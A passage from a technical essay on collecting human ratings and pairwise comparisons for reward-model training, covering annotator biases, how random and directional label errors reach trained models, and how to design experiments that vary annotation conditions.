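Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but guessing could also produce many consistent preferences, because annotators could not declare a tie and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts from the three to five people who judged each pair. If everyone chose at random between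 "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", three annotators would all agree 25 per cent of the time, at least three out of four would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and at least three out of five would always agree. Interpreting the 45.5 per cent would therefore require knowing how many people judged each pair.

The opposite mismatch was rarer. In 7.4 per cent of all pairs, the helpfulness scores differed but there was no overall preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreements that cancelled out in the average, as when two people slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B. Every annotator had to pick a side, so the lack of an overall preference does not mean that they found the answers equally good.

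In the researchers' early experiments, ratings converted into comparisons were poor training data for Bradley-Terry models. When they trained each type of reward model on data collected for it, the results were close. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the better of two models trained on ratings scored 93.0, and models trained only on comparisons scored between 91.5 and 92.7. Training on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons raised the best score to 93.7, so the two formats may contain partly different information.

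### Whether comparisons are more reliable

Researchers often say that people judge more reliably when they compare than when they rate. The best recent support comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, published in May 2026. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs. The experts agreed more on rankings based on comparisons than on those based on ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 versus 0.697, where 1 means that everyone ranks the items identically.

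But the comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7. For each quality, an expert scored a painting once but compared it with others about 24 times, and a ranking built from more judgments will usually be steadier. For a fairer test, the researchers also converted the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs. Direct comparisons still produced more agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for the converted ratings. Some of this advantage may come from practice, because the experts always did the ratings first.

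People have habits when comparing items, just as they do when using a rating scale. The share of ties ranged from zero for one expert to 25.7 per cent for another. Every expert also chose painting A more than half the time (52.8 to 70.0 per cent). Better paintings may have appeared more often as A. But if the experts favoured whichever painting was A, and all saw the paintings in the same positions, this shared bias would have made their rankings more similar without making them more accurate.

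Song and colleagues' results suggest that seeing two items together improves agreement more than choosing between them does. The same three translators judged each translation in every format. When they marked errors in two translations side by side instead of separately, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for translations from Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for translations into German. When they only chose the better translation, it was 0.24 for both. In a small survey for *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons brought only some raters closer to the others, while ratings worked better for the rest.

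Higher agreement also does not show that people are judging the intended quality, because annotators who are all swayed by a confident tone will agree with each other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features sway AI judges by rewriting the losing answer from each pair to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges' preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the answers, but in 9 per cent when they scored them separately.

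Coarse scores may look robust partly because they rarely change. Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test, though, in which one answer was clearly worse because it broke formatting rules. Making that answer sound confident sharply reduced the accuracy of the AI judges' comparisons but had almost no effect on the accuracy of their separate scores. People may behave differently from AI judges, and rating answers separately does not completely protect them from being swayed by confidence. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study tended to give confident answers higher scores even though they rated each answer separately.

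In *PersEvalBench*, by contrast, comparing was more accurate than scoring. Its answers differed in the quality the judges had to assess, whereas Tripathi and colleagues had added an irrelevant difference. Comparing seems to make the differences between two answers more prominent, which helps only if those differences are relevant.

### What each format loses

Ratings lose small differences between answers, and their meaning depends on each person's standards. Comparisons don't show how good the answers are overall, or usually how much better one is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of two pairs of answers, one where the worse answer contains an obvious spelling mistake and one where it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry formula would assign both pairs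 similar gaps in reward.

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly people preferred one answer to another by asking how much they would pay to replace one with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Naming a price took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing an answer. However, prices can also be distorted, as the preference reversals between bets showed.

Another option is to collect ratings and comparisons at once. Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six interfaces with 360 people in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in October 2026). Participants gave feedback on text summaries or photo colours, and software used it to propose new versions. People who rated one version at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two.

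Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which people place several versions on a labelled scale, ranking and rating them together. For photos, the hybrid did better than all five other interfaces on measures of how much people liked the versions. For text, the results show a clear advantage only over rating one version at a time. People who used the hybrid were not significantly more satisfied in either task than those who chose between two versions. In the text task, people who had to rank every version without ties answered "I don't know" more often.

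Ratings and comparisons can conflict even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose five people rate two answers about back pain on a seven-point scale. Answer B is clearer, but it recommends exercise for a symptom that needs urgent medical attention, and only two of the five notice.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 5 | 6 | B |
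| Annotators 4 and 5 (each) | 6 | 2 | A |
| All five | 5.4 on average | 4.4 on average | B, by 3 to 2 |

Every annotator prefers the answer she rated higher. Yet a reward model fitted to the average ratings would put A ahead by a full point, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices would put B ahead by 0.41. The models disagree because the average rating depends on how much higher each person rated one answer than the other, which the choices don't record. Adding more annotators in the same proportions would not resolve the conflict.

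Here the average is the better guide, because annotators 4 and 5 have found a serious error. But the same numbers could come from two people who always use the ends of the scale. If they usually rate two answers four points apart and the others usually rate them one point apart, a researcher could divide each gap by that person's usual gap. B would then lead by 0.2 on average. That correction would be fair if the two annotators only disliked B's tone, but it would hide the danger if they were right about the symptom. A doctor could check answer B to find out whether they were right.

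## Whether the distortions cancel out or reach the trained model

Developers usually rely on many judgments. HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022, contains about 169,000 comparisons. A few thousand mistakes among them might do no harm if they favour no particular kind of answer, but they could change what a model learns if they all favour the same kind.

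### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a share P of annotators would pick answer A if nothing went wrong, and each choice then flips at random with probability e. The recorded share for A consists of the A choices that survive and the B choices that flip:

recorded share = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If 70 per cent prefer A and 10 per cent of choices flip, the recorded share is 66 per cent. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

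recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

so flips shrink A's lead but cannot reverse it while e is below one half. More judgments make up for the smaller lead. The number a developer needs to identify the winner with the same confidence grows by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent flips, 2.8 times at 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

A reward model trained on these choices should still rank the two answers correctly, but it will underestimate the gap between them. In the example, the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. For some purposes the ranking is enough. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks all answers in the same order as the true reward, fully training a language model on it improves the model on average. The result may still be worse than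 a model trained on the true reward.

Not every error shrinks as annotators are added. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

label = true value + item error + annotator error + momentary error

Item error comes from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone. Annotator error is one person's lasting tendency, and momentary error comes from things like tiredness or distraction. Suppose the labels are scores out of 100 and each kind of error has a standard deviation of 10. A single score is typically off by about 17 points, and the average of ten annotators' scores by about 11. The average of a thousand is still off by about 10, because every score contains the same item error. If everyone reads the same instructions, any error those instructions cause behaves like item error, so averaging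 doesn't remove it.

### What a directional error does

Suppose the instructions lead annotators to favour longer answers. Answer A is better, but B's extra length adds 0.5 to its reward. The table compares this with random flips:

| A's true lead in reward | Choose A, no error | Choose A, 10% random flips | Choose A, length favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
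| 3 | 95% | 86% | 92% |

Random flips do more damage to the lopsided pair, but only the length effect makes the worse answer, B, win, and it does so when the two answers are close. With 101 annotators judging the close pair, A would win the majority 79 per cent of the time with random flips, but only about 7 per cent of the time with the length effect. With a thousand annotators and the length effect, B would be almost certain to win.

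A reward model cannot detect this error from the choices alone. If a feature such as length adds to an answer's appeal, the choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with

fitted reward = true reward + d × feature

where d is the strength of the effect. The reward model learns that length is good in itself and applies this to answers nobody has judged.

Training the language model can then magnify the effect. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of that training, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

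old probability × exp(reward / τ)

where τ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take two equally good answers, one confident and one cautious, that the model initially writes equally often. If annotators pick the confident one 62 per cent of the time, its fitted reward is 0.5 higher. With τ at 0.1, the trained model would write it exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the cautious one. Real training only approximates this result, and it magnifies true preferences in the same way. Random flips, however, would have left the two answers tied.

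Some consistent errors are harmless. If new instructions make annotators take a point off every answer, the difference between any two answers' scores stays the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematic shifts in the labels barely changed reward models' scores on two standard tests. Random labels did more harm, though scores fell gradually. On RewardBench, the score was 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were random, 0.72 when three quarters were, and 0.53, close to chance, when all of them were.

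### Position and instructions

Randomizing the order of the answers turns a position effect into random error, which weakens measured preferences but favours neither answer. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and being on the left adds 1 to an answer's reward, the result is the same as if about 9 per cent of choices had been flipped at random.

Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general version for annotators whose error rate depends on whether the first or second answer is better. A reward model gives an answer the same score in either position, so randomly swapping the recorded positions merges the two rates into one. In one of their examples, the first answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs. The labels are always right for those pairs and wrong half the time for the rest, which is equivalent to flipping 10 per cent of all labels at random.

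The paper also mentions an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3, whatever their quality. Swapping positions cannot remove this bias, because the annotator favours GPT-4's answer on either side of the screen. Swapping also cannot remove the effect of a guideline that makes confident answers look better. If every annotator reads the guideline, they all rate confident answers higher in both positions, so no opposite error cancels the effect.

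### Five versions of one task

*Annotation Sensitivity* tested whether differences between versions of a labelling task affect the trained model. In late 2022, 917 annotators in the United States labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task and collected three labels per tweet in each version. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested each classifier on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five versions.

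Each accuracy figure in the table is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets that annotators labelled "yes" and its accuracy on tweets they labelled "no", so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
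| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Annotators found a quarter more hate speech in version D than in version A, but the version made little difference to classifier accuracy, which ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Classifiers also did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the others. They might have done better if they had learned the quirks of their own version.

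However, two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.53 between the majority labels from pairs of versions and 0.79 between the predictions of the classifiers trained on them. For offensive language, the averages were 0.69 and 0.81. Training therefore seems to have removed much of the disagreement between versions, as expected for random error, but not all of it.

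Version A had the clearest effect on the trained classifiers. For offensive language, agreement among the classifiers trained on the other four versions was 0.86 to 0.90, but their agreement with version A's classifier was only 0.68 to 0.75. Version A's classifier was also the least accurate. The researchers suspect this version is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

Different people labelled each version, so the classifiers would have differed somewhat even if the versions had been identical. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of the versions. But it may understate the risk, because these classifiers only label tweets and no language model was trained to score well with them. Such training could have amplified a small bias.

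### Swapped labels in reward models

Wu tested how artificial errors affect reward models by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Wu then trained DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion, on the altered data. DeBERTa's accuracy on untouched pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent swapped.

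The model's choices changed more than its accuracy did. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, DeBERTa picked a different winner from the model trained on unswapped labels in about 11 per cent of pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so DeBERTa must have gone from right to wrong on about 6 per cent of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5 per cent.

The reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, shrank faster. It halved for DeBERTa when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped, and for Gemma when 33 per cent were. Random flips shrink reward gaps even when they leave the ranking intact, though Wu describes the result as halving the reward signal. The formula for random flips implies that the gap should halve at about 25 per cent flips for a near tie, and at 15 per cent for a pair on which 95 per cent of people agree. A developer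 could compensate for uniformly halved rewards by halving τ.

DeBERTa also came to rely more on length, a less harmless change. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the rankings still tended to favour longer answers. Random errors may therefore bias a model in a particular direction, if learning less about quality makes it rely more on features that are easy to learn.

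Wu also reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing either the clearest or the closest pairs. Reversing the clearest pairs changed DeBERTa's preferred answer in 23 per cent of test pairs. Reversing the closest changed it in 40 per cent, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44 per cent). Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Bradley-Terry training weights each pair by the probability the model gives to its label being wrong, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a reward gap of 3. But reversing the label on the second pair would raise its weight to 0.95, so the formula does not by itself explain why reversing close pairs changed more preferences.

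The result is still relevant, because condition effects also tend to change the winner in close pairs. But Wu's test was far harsher than a typical condition effect, because it reversed every label in the closest group. The length effect in the earlier example only moved a close pair from 55 per cent for A to 43 per cent.

To test whether swapped labels make a reward model choose worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selections. Selecting by reward improved the score by 0.335 when the labels were intact and by practically nothing when half were swapped. This is expected, since swapping half the labels makes them random. The test also favours the intact model by using it as the judge. It involved no reinforcement learning, and Wu notes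 that production reward models usually have at least 7 billion parameters.

Wu chose the error rates in advance and swapped the labels by computer, so these errors do not reflect how often annotators make mistakes or which pairs they get wrong. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the original labels were already wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 39 per cent and argues that ambiguous prompts produce more errors than clear ones.

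### Errors tied to length and formatting

A more direct comparison of random and directional errors comes from Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. In one series of tests they flipped labels at random. In the other they flipped them according to length, so that shorter answers seemed better. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the answer that people had preferred:

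| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-based flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

At a flip rate of 10 per cent, random errors lowered the score by one point and length-based errors by almost twelve. The figures don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the gap between the two kinds of error is much larger. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels, performed well with random flips but fell to 44.9 per cent, worse than chance, at the highest rate of length-based flips. Here too the errors were artificial, and a consistent bias towards short answers may be stronger than any bias an instruction would produce.

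Far fewer biased comparisons can teach a model a formatting preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added comparisons in which the preferred answer contained a list and the rejected one did not. These made up 0.7 per cent of the training data, yet they raised the rate at which the reward model chose answers with lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent. By contrast, flipping 0.7 per cent of labels at random could change the recorded share for any pair by at most 0.7 points. The original data probably contained little consistent evidence about lists, so a few comparisons that all favoured them could determine the model's preference.

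Reward models favour such features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models and concluded that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. But neither paper shows that the way annotators were asked caused those patterns. Annotators might like bold text under any instructions, or better answers might contain more of it.

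### From a measured effect to a deployed model

In at least one experiment, the wording of a question affected the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to the choices people made in the delivery-van task. When the question encouraged people to judge by a particular rule and the learning method assumed that rule, the fitted rewards led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the neutral question. But the experiment was small, and the task was a simple grid with known rewards.

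Using AI annotators would not avoid the problem. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* under several task designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech had a standard deviation across designs of 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for the human annotators, although the models and humans were not given the same designs. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7, so a developer cannot assume that a correction designed for people will suit an AI annotator. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on the labels and leave the effect on trained models to future work.

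Ghafouri and colleagues also call it an open question whether filtering out inconsistent annotators, which flips some majority labels, would improve a reward model.

Nobody appears to have traced an effect of annotation conditions, measured in real annotators, through a reward model and into a chatbot that people use. Voters in the French arena, for example, heavily penalize text that appears all at once, but the effect on a model trained on their votes is unknown. If fast and slow delivery were spread evenly over all kinds of answers, the penalty would mostly add random error. But if one model's answers usually arrived faster, a reward model could learn to score that model's style lower.

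How much a known bias in the reward changes the chatbot also depends on τ. If τ were 1 instead of 0.1, the model in the earlier example would write the confident answer only 1.6 times as often as the cautious one.

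## How to design a test that varies the conditions

The effects of conditions vary so much between tasks that a company has to test its own annotators instead of relying on published results. Suppose a company is about to collect comparisons of AI answers to medical questions, and wants to know whether annotators' preferences depend on which answer comes first or on whether they are asked to pick the better answer or the worse one. If invariance holds, neither should affect which answer they prefer.

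### Items and conditions

About a third of the pairs should be close in quality, because a weak effect is most likely to change the winner when the answers are close. Another third should have one answer that is plainly wrong, to show whether annotators are reading and whether habit ever outweighs an obvious difference. In the rest, each answer should be better in a different way, such as a brilliant explanation with a serious mistake paired with a plain, adequate one. If people build their preferences as they answer, the question they are asked should matter most for these mixed pairs.

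Judges who take no part in the test should sort the pairs beforehand, and a small pilot should check their work, because a pair that looks clear may not be. Two options can differ on every point and still appeal equally to the person choosing. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, studied surveys in which people choose between two short profiles, for example of political candidates, with details filled in at random by a computer. They found no systematic sign that people repeated their choices more reliably when the profiles differed a lot than when they were similar.

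Sorting the pairs by the annotators' own first answers can create a false effect. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews a well-known case. People rate items such as music CDs, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen CD's rating tends to rise, as if choosing it had made people like it more. Chen and Risen pointed out that this can happen without any change in preference. Someone who picks one of two equally rated CDs probably liked it slightly more all along, and her second rating will tend to show this. Similarly, if the company retested only the pairs that annotators had called lopsided, the second round would look less decisive under any condition, because some of the first verdicts would have been flukes.

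The company should change one feature at a time, or cross several features so that every combination occurs. If the "worse" question also came with a new screen layout, nobody could tell which change had affected the answers. Crossing two orders with two questions gives four conditions, and every judgment can be used to compare both the orders and the questions. Reiter and colleagues crossed three features to get 12 task designs for language models.

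Crossing also shows whether one feature changes the effect of another, which is called an interaction. An annotator who habitually clicks on the left will make the left-hand answer win when she is asked for the better one and lose when she is asked for the worse one. If she is instead more impressed by whatever she reads first, the first answer will gain under both questions. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, notes that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. That rule assumes the two effects are equally large. If the position effect reverses completely between the questions, as it would with the clicking habit, the interaction is twice as large as the position effect under either question, so detecting it takes no more judgments than detecting a position effect that stays the same.

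### Assignment, repeats and checks

A computer should assign the conditions at random, rather than giving one version to the first hundred annotators and the other to the next hundred. Each pair should appear equally often under all four conditions, and each annotator should get their own shuffled list. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts and colleagues showed each model's answers first as often as second, so a preference for one position could not favour any model.

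The test has to repeat some pairs, preferably without the annotator noticing. In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, people made five choices and then saw the first one again with the profiles on opposite sides. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing, even when the researchers asked them to explain their choices. AI answers are longer than these profiles and may be easier to remember, so a gap of at least 12 items, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, is safer. The company should also ask annotators at the end whether they noticed any repeats.

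Clayton and colleagues prefer a gap of minutes because people are then likely to have the same considerations in mind both times. A gap of days reduces the influence of memory but gives people time to change their minds. Whichever it chooses, the company should use the same gap for pairs repeated unchanged and pairs repeated under a new condition. Otherwise an effect of time would look like an effect of the condition.

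A few pairs should contain the same answer twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, each annotator saw two such pairs among about 42, and annotators gave them the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. When the task is to pick the better answer, an attentive annotator will call these pairs a tie if ties are allowed. If they aren't, her choices directly measure the position effect, because the two answers differ only in position.

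The same study included three pairs of answers designed to mislead annotators. The answers in each pair said different things but had the same headings, bullet points, and opening and closing phrases. Annotators rated these pairs lower for similarity of meaning than ordinary pairs of the same kind (1.75 to 2.50, against 2.62), but at least as high for overall similarity (2.13 to 2.63, against 2.13). Three pairs is a small sample, but the results suggest that matching layout raised the overall scores. A company worried that length sways its annotators could similarly include pairs in which the worse answer is much longer.

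The software should record the order of the items and the time spent on each. *What Catches the Eye?* recommends comparing early judgments with late ones and checking whether the preference for one side grows during the task. However, its researchers could not confirm that their survey tool had saved the data for this analysis.

Finally, the company should write down its analysis plan before collecting answers. The plan should name the main comparison, the direction it expects, the number of judgments and the rules for excluding people. Attention checks used to exclude people should come before the conditions begin, as in Clayton and colleagues' surveys. If the "worse" question confuses people and the company later drops everyone who seems confused, it will remove part of the effect it wanted to measure.

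### One condition per person or all of them

If each annotator works under only one condition, nothing can carry over from another, and she is unlikely to guess what the test is about. But her personal tastes then affect the results for that condition alone. If she works under both conditions, her tastes affect both equally and cancel out when the two are compared, so the test usually needs many fewer judgments.

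Giving each person more than one condition can distort the results if the first condition changes how they respond to the next. The instruction about training an AI in Treiman and colleagues' experiments had this kind of carry-over effect, so a test of it needs separate groups. Other tasks show less carry-over. *Newsalyze* (2021), a study of how to reveal bias in news articles, gave each respondent several sets of tasks and found weak carry-over between them. Clayton and colleagues report no evidence of carry-over in eight surveys, but they give only the largest p-value from their tests, 0.18. The smallest would have been more informative.

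*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes a way to look for carry-over in any test with random assignment. The researcher measures how well the earlier items a person saw predict her current choice. A computer then redraws the earlier items many times, following the original randomization rules, and repeats the calculation. If the real items predict the choice better than almost all of the redrawn sets, they influenced it.

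The medical test can use both approaches. Every annotator can see answers in both orders, since annotators expect the better answer to be on the left sometimes. The question should change only once, halfway through, with half of the annotators starting with "better" and half with "worse". Annotators should not learn about the second question until they reach it. Comparing the two groups on their first halves then shows the effect of the wording without carry-over from the other question. If this effect clearly differs from the one found by comparing each annotator's answers to both questions, the first question probably influenced answers to the second.

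### What each view predicts

The three views of a changed answer lead to different patterns. The table separates guessing from habit, and both from a firm preference about something else:

| What lies behind the answers | Agreement on unchanged repeats | Agreement across conditions | Direction of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stable preference, reported with error | High for clear pairs, near 50% for close ones | The same as on repeats | Even, if errors are equally common under both conditions |
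| A preference that the question helps to create | Often high | Lower than on repeats, mainly for mixed pairs | Towards whatever the condition makes prominent |
| No preference, and guessing | Near 50% | Near 50% | Even |
| No preference, and a habit such as clicking left | High | Low when the sides swap | Follows the position |
| A stable preference about another question | High | High, unless new wording clears up the misunderstanding | Towards the intended question, if at all |

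Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar scheme that uses repeated questions to find non-attitudes, changes in wording to find constructed preferences, and changes in order to find satisficing. None of these tests detects a consistent misreading, so the company also has to ask some annotators how they understood the question.

Few annotators will fit a single row of the table, and the direction in which their choices shift is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because noise alone can make choices lean one way, as Bhatia and Loomes showed. Repeating questions unchanged provides a check. If annotators still drift towards the plain answers, practice or fatigue is causing the drift.

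### Why some pairs must come back unchanged

Suppose 30 per cent of verdicts change when the question changes, and 20 per cent change when the same question is repeated under the same conditions. Only the 10-point difference can be attributed to the change in question. Without the unchanged repeats, the company might attribute all 30 points to it.

*PARIKSHA* and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* both lack this baseline because they reversed every repeated pair. Fewer than 10 per cent of the verdicts in *PARIKSHA* changed, so the position effect cannot have been large, but the data don't show how many of those changes it caused. Clayton and colleagues ran three additional surveys to compare repeats that kept the profiles on the same sides with repeats that swapped them. Agreement differed too little between the two to affect their conclusions.

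The 10 points measure extra disagreement, which is not the same as the size of the effect. Let p be the chance that an annotator prefers A under one condition and q the chance under the other. If her answers are otherwise independent,

disagreement across conditions − average disagreement on unchanged repeats = (p − q)²

A condition that moves her from 70 to 60 per cent therefore adds only one point of disagreement (0.1² = 0.01). To add ten points, it would have to, for example, completely reverse her preference on one pair in ten, or move it from 75 to 25 per cent on four pairs in ten. Counting changed answers is a poor way to find a small effect, though it can detect effects that push different pairs in opposite directions.

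Each condition needs its own repeats because the formula uses the average disagreement between repeats across both conditions. Suppose an annotator prefers A 90 per cent of the time under a clear question and 70 per cent under a confusing one. Her verdicts will differ 18 per cent of the time when the clear question is repeated, 42 per cent when the confusing one is repeated, and 34 per cent between the two questions. The baseline is therefore 30 per cent, and changing the question adds only 4 points. Repeating only the clear question would make the effect look like 16 points.

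### How many times to ask

Two answers per pair are enough for this baseline, but they cannot show what kind of error people make. The 68 per cent repeat agreement in the memory study could arise if people gave the answer they prefer 80 per cent of the time on every pair, or if they answered some pairs the same way every time and others at random. Asking the same person again would eventually reveal her preference in the first case, but in the second it would never reveal one on the pairs she answers at random.

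| | 80% reliable on every pair | Certain on 36%, tossing a coin on 64% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two answers agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three answers all agree | 52% | 52% |
| Four answers all agree | 41% | 44% |
| Four answers split two and two | 15% | 24% |

Collecting a third answer doesn't help distinguish the two cases. The chance that two answers agree is 1 − 2p(1 − p), and the chance that three agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend only on the average of p(1 − p), which is the same in the two cases.

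Four answers per pair can distinguish the cases, mainly by how often the answers split evenly. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between even-split rates of 15 and 24 per cent (80 per cent power), a test would need about 150 pairs that one person had judged four times. Detecting the difference between 41 and 44 per cent unanimous answers with the same power would need about 2,300.

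Asking people the same question several times can separate real inconsistencies from mistakes. A person violates transitivity if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with a consistent ranking who makes a mistake on 10 per cent of choices will appear to do this 9 per cent of the time. In *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice between gambles four times, used the repeats to estimate error rates, and put real violations of transitivity at about 3 per cent.

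### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry formula

For order, the company can estimate the effect and the preference together by adding one term to the standard formula. The logit of a probability P is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which turns the Bradley-Terry formula into a simple difference between rewards. The extended version is

logit P(A chosen) = r_A − r_B + g, if A comes first

logit P(A chosen) = r_A − r_B − g, if A comes second

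where g is the advantage of coming first, and a negative g favours the second answer. Suppose annotators choose A 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The logits are 0.85 and 0.41. Half their difference gives g, about 0.22, and their average gives the reward gap, about 0.63. Without any position effect, people would choose A about 65 per cent of the time.

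A plain average of 70 and 60 also gives 65, so the extra term hardly matters for an effect this small. The term matters for large effects, where a plain average can make a clear preference look like a near tie but the formula still recovers the full gap.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compared 128,151 pairs of policy proposals and chose the first 55.8 per cent of the time. That rate would give a g of 0.23 for two equally attractive proposals. The researchers balanced the proposals' features across the two positions, so this preference did not distort their estimates of which features people liked.

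Using a single g means assuming that position shifts every annotator's judgment of every pair by the same amount. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that a worker sometimes judges the items on merit and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features such as position or background design. Its model estimates how often each worker does this and which features influence that worker. On real crowdsourced data, the model ranked items more accurately than earlier methods.

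Both models can fit the 70 and 60 per cent exactly. In a simple version of the second, annotators automatically pick the first answer 10 per cent of the time and otherwise choose A two times out of three. The models make different predictions for pairs with an obvious winner, which is another reason to include such pairs. If the better answer has a reward 3 higher, the first model, with a g of 0.22, predicts that annotators will choose it 96 per cent of the time when it comes first and 94 per cent when it comes second. The second model predicts 96 and 86 per cent.

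### Testing for a shift

McNemar's test is a simple way to check whether changing the question moves people in one direction. It uses only the pairs on which the same person gave different verdicts under the two conditions. Suppose annotators judge 200 mixed pairs under both questions and 60 verdicts change. In 40 cases, the annotator preferred the brilliant but flawed answer under "better" and the plain one under "worse". In the other 20, she did the opposite. If the question had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. The test statistic is

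(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. Chance would produce a split this uneven only slightly more than once in a hundred tests.

The test does not use the 140 unchanged verdicts. It also would not detect a question that moved 30 verdicts one way and 30 the other, so the company should compare the number of changed verdicts with the number that change when the task is repeated under the same conditions.

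McNemar's test treats every changed verdict as separate evidence, although one annotator with an unusual reading of "worse" might account for 15 of the 40 changes. The simplest remedy is to calculate each annotator's net shift and test whether the average differs from zero. A mixed model does this more efficiently. For each judgment, it adds up the difference between the two answers, the average effect of the condition, and the annotator's general tendency and individual response to the condition. It assumes that annotators' tendencies are spread around an average and estimates that spread, so someone with only ten judgments has little influence.

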